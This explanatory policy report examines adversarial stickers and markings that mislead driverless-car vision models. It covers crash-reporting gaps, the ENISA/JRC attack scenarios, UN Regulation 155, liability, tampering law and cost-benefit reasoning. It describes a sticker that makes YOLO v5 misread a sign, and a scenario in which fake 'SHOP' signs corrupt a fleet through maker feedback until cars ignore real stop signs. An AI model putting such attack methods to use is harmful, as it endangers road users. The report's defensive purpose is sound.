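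California could improve on this simply by adding a box for the condition of nearby signs and markings, with a photograph, to its own form for driverless car crashes. That form, the California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template*, relies on the federal definitions.

### What the lack of confirmed attacks can show

Suppose markings had really caused $M$ crashes, and for each one there was an independent chance $d$ that somebody would identify the marking as the cause. The chance that nobody has yet confirmed a single case is

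$$P(\text{none confirmed}) = (1-d)^M.$$

As invented figures, take a 50 per cent chance that the maker reports the crash, a 20 per cent chance that someone then examines the sign or road surface, and a 30 per cent chance that this person recognises the marking. Then

$$d = 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.03.$$

After 23 such crashes, the chance of having no confirmed case would still be about 50 per cent. If $d$ were 0.5, that chance would be only 3 per cent after five crashes.

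The clean record is therefore better evidence for robotaxis than for private cars, because robotaxi companies must report many more of their crashes and have video. Waymo reviews footage from its cars and has alerted police to passengers' behaviour, according to International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*. A company that saw one of its cars drive past a stop sign without stopping would probably check the sign. No one does a comparable review for owners of Level 2 cars.

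The record also makes it unlikely that some kinds of attack have happened, whatever the car. A marking that fooled many models on a busy road for weeks would probably cause several crashes in the same place, and police or residents would notice. The record could miss a sticker that affects one model on a quiet road, because the sticker could stay for a year and cause a single crash that everyone blames on the driver.

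### What the ENISA and JRC report recommends

Dede and colleagues describe five attack scenarios, the first of which is altered signs and lane markings. They rate its impact as medium to high but its risk of spreading as low, because an altered marking affects only the cars that pass it. They expect road crews to be able to undo an alteration within hours of its discovery, which matches the fastest repair deadlines.

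The scenario lists both carmakers and road infrastructure as involved, but none of its five countermeasures is work for road crews. The countermeasures are for carmakers to train the model to resist attacks, duplicate hardware, combine several sensors, compare signs with a stored map, and receive sign content by radio. They do not include driver monitoring or limits on where automation runs. Only the map comparison could serve as an interim measure.

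To illustrate the scenario, the team trained YOLO v5 on images of German roads and then altered one of the images. A change about the size of a sticker made the model label a "keep right" sign as "priority road". In a second attack, which assumes that a hacker can alter the camera's data inside the car, the model detected more than 100 signs in a scene that had two. The team did not print a sticker or drive past one, so the rooftop tests on real cars are a better guide to the danger.

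The report's advice on validation and incidents is more useful here. Dede and colleagues recommend these steps:

- **Validation.** Makers should test models and data throughout a vehicle's life, and compare how the car handles the same situation before and after an update.
- **Records.** Makers should keep logs that let an investigator reconstruct a decision after a crash. The crashed BlueCruise cars lacked exactly this for speed limits.
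- **Incident handling.** Response plans should cover failures of AI, the industry should have mandatory standards for reporting AI security incidents, and senior managers should take part in drills.

In another of their scenarios, an attacker exploits the way a maker corrects errors. The attacker puts up a sign that looks like a stop sign but reads "SHOP". Cars stop for it and flag it as odd, and a reviewer at the maker tells the system not to stop. After enough repetitions, an update teaches the whole fleet to ignore such signs. The attacker can then make cars ignore a real stop sign by changing it to "SHOP" with one sticker. A maker that collects reports of mismatched signs to find altered ones would need to check what is at the roadside before training on the reports.

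### Whether UN Regulation 155 covers a sticker

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types. It applies in countries that use UN approvals, which the United States does not. Manufacturers must assess and reduce the risks, monitor for new attacks after sale, and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

The argument that the regulation leaves out adversarial markings rests on its wording. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any of these. Its annex of threats doesn't mention altered signs or road markings. The nearest entry concerns false information from a sensor, but the example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Another entry covers information from an untrusted source, but the remedy is to verify that a message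 is authentic, which a car can't do with painted markings. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records a unanimous vote to improve the annex's examples of spoofing, but the examples still concern radio and satellite messages.

However, the regulation can reasonably be read to cover adversarial markings. Makers must consider "any other relevant risk" as well as the listed ones, and a published attack on a maker's own car looks relevant. The regulation also defines a mitigation as any measure that reduces risk, and it requires a suitable alternative where the listed mitigations are not enough. A maker could therefore offer a speed cap, an ODD limit or stricter driver monitoring. An approval authority that accepted this reading could demand a remedy, and could withdraw the maker's cybersecurity certificate if the response fell short. No authority is known to have done so over a marking.

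Engineering standards divide the problem in a similar way. The regulation cites three as examples of what approval staff should know: ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics; ISO/PAS 21448 (now the full standard ISO 21448), which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but misjudges its surroundings; and ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Putting stickers on a stop sign doesn't damage a vehicle's electronics or require hacking, so ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are the closest fit, although engineers usually apply them to accidental errors. Restricting a function is a normal response under ISO 21448, so a maker could use the standard to justify an ODD limit.

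The table compares the three official documents on the interim measures.

| Document | Driver monitoring | ODD limits | Finding and repairing altered signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA and JRC report (Dede and colleagues) | Described as a fatigue warning, not as a defence | Not among the countermeasures | Repair within hours of discovery; nothing on inspection |
| UN Regulation 155 (UNECE) | Not listed; possible as an alternative mitigation | Not listed; possible as an alternative mitigation | Outside its scope, which is vehicles |
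| US crash reporting order (NHTSA) | No requirement | Companies state whether the car was within its ODD | No requirement |

Separate UN and EU rules do require driver monitoring, but their purpose is to deal with distraction, not attacks.

### Who has to act once somebody reports a marking

The road operator is the right first contact because it can remove the marking for everyone, but a driver may call the police instead. One American police procedure, *Road, Signal, Sign Defects, and Utility Outages* (2015), requires employees to report sign defects that could create a hazard, but an officer may not consider an altered stop sign defective if they can still read it easily.

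The maker can protect its cars in other places by changing the software, restricting the function or warning owners, which matters if the same sticker would work on any stop sign. The remedy in Waymo's November 2026 recall was a software update, so the cars stayed in service (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

If a maker refuses, NHTSA can seek a recall. The agency treats Level 2 and higher systems as vehicle equipment, so a maker must recall them for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It seems to be untested whether a weakness to stickers is such a defect. A maker could blame the person who put up the sticker. NHTSA could answer that the Autosteer recall also dealt with other people's foreseeable behaviour, namely drivers' misuse of the system. The agency's case would be much stronger if ordinary dirt or graffiti caused the same error.

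Road authorities and vehicle makers have no well-established way to warn each other. The closest effort covers roadworks. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 News that transportation agencies were working to feed construction information into data exchanges that connect to vehicles, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. Such exchanges could also carry reports of altered signs, and cars could use them to report suspected defects. Until then, a road crew that finds a strange sticker has to guess which makers to tell. Publishing a contact address for each maker and road authority would be an inexpensive first step.

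### Penalties for tampering

Criminal law is easiest to apply when there is visible damage. California's vandalism law allows a misdemeanour or felony charge, depending on the damage and the person's record. Penalties include fines, jail and repair costs. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man under this law who was tearing parts off a Waymo car. In Denver, the district attorney's office brought no charges over the egg-throwing because it saw no damage and therefore no crime, although it was looking for another legal way to stop the man.

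Someone who uses a sticker that peels off cleanly might be hard to prosecute. In England and Wales, the Highways Act 1980 makes it an offence to pull down or obliterate a traffic sign without lawful authority. Painting over a speed limit obliterates the sign, but putting a few small stickers on a stop sign that every driver can still read may not. A poster on a private fence doesn't touch an official sign, so the offence would not seem to cover it. If someone were hurt, prosecutors could bring more serious charges, but they would have to show that the marking had caused the crash.

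A law making it an offence to place a marking intended to mislead an automated vehicle would close that gap. It would be hard to enforce against someone who leaves a patch at night, and careless wording could criminalise researchers who test such patches on closed roads.

### Whether to spend money before the first attack

Anyone arguing against early spending can point to recent failures in which nobody had altered a sign. In May 2026 a Waymo car carrying Elliot Slade drove through the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101 and sped up, and a patrol car was soon behind it. In November another drove through police tape at a crash scene, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). The same month, a drunk driver using Tesla's self-driving mode hit arrow boards at roadworks in Indiana, according to Construction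 Equipment's *Drunk Driver Puts Tesla in Self-Driving Mode, Hits Arrow Boards* (2026).

The Drive argues that an attack on a stop sign has limited effect because a self-driving car will still sense cross traffic and brake. This is reasonable for robotaxis with sensors on all sides, but less convincing for a Level 2 car at a junction where a building hides the crossing road. It also doesn't apply to a patch that steers the car out of its lane. In the Camry test, automatic emergency braking never triggered.

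The main argument for acting early is that responses are slow. Dede and colleagues observe that organisations often take security seriously only after an incident, because people assume that bad things happen to others. A carmaker that waits for an incident will still need time to design, test and deploy a fix. The Autosteer recall came more than two years after the investigation began. Meanwhile, an attacker who finds a sticker that works on one popular model can publish the pattern, and anyone with a printer can use it on that model anywhere.

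The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the interim measures also prevent ordinary crashes. Let $C$ be the yearly cost of a measure, $B$ the value of the ordinary harm it prevents each year, $H$ the harm that a wave of attacks would do, $r$ the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and $p$ the chance of such a wave in a given year. The measure is worth its cost if

$$p > \frac{C - B}{r \times H}.$$

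If a measure costs $2 million a year and would prevent half of a $20 million harm, $p$ must be above 20 per cent for that benefit alone to justify the cost. A probability that high is hard to defend when there is no confirmed attack. If the measure also prevents $1.8 million of ordinary harm a year, 2 per cent is enough. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two thresholds is the main point in the dispute.

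Stricter driver monitoring and faster replacement of unreadable signs would probably be worth their cost even if no attack ever happened. Inspecting every road for malicious patches would not justify its cost, at least while nobody is known to have laid one. Recording which signs a car detected before a crash and photographing the signs and road surface afterwards cost so little that they are worth doing at almost any value of $p$. Both would help explain ordinary crashes, and they would raise $d$ enough for a lack of confirmed attacks to be some evidence that attacks are rare.
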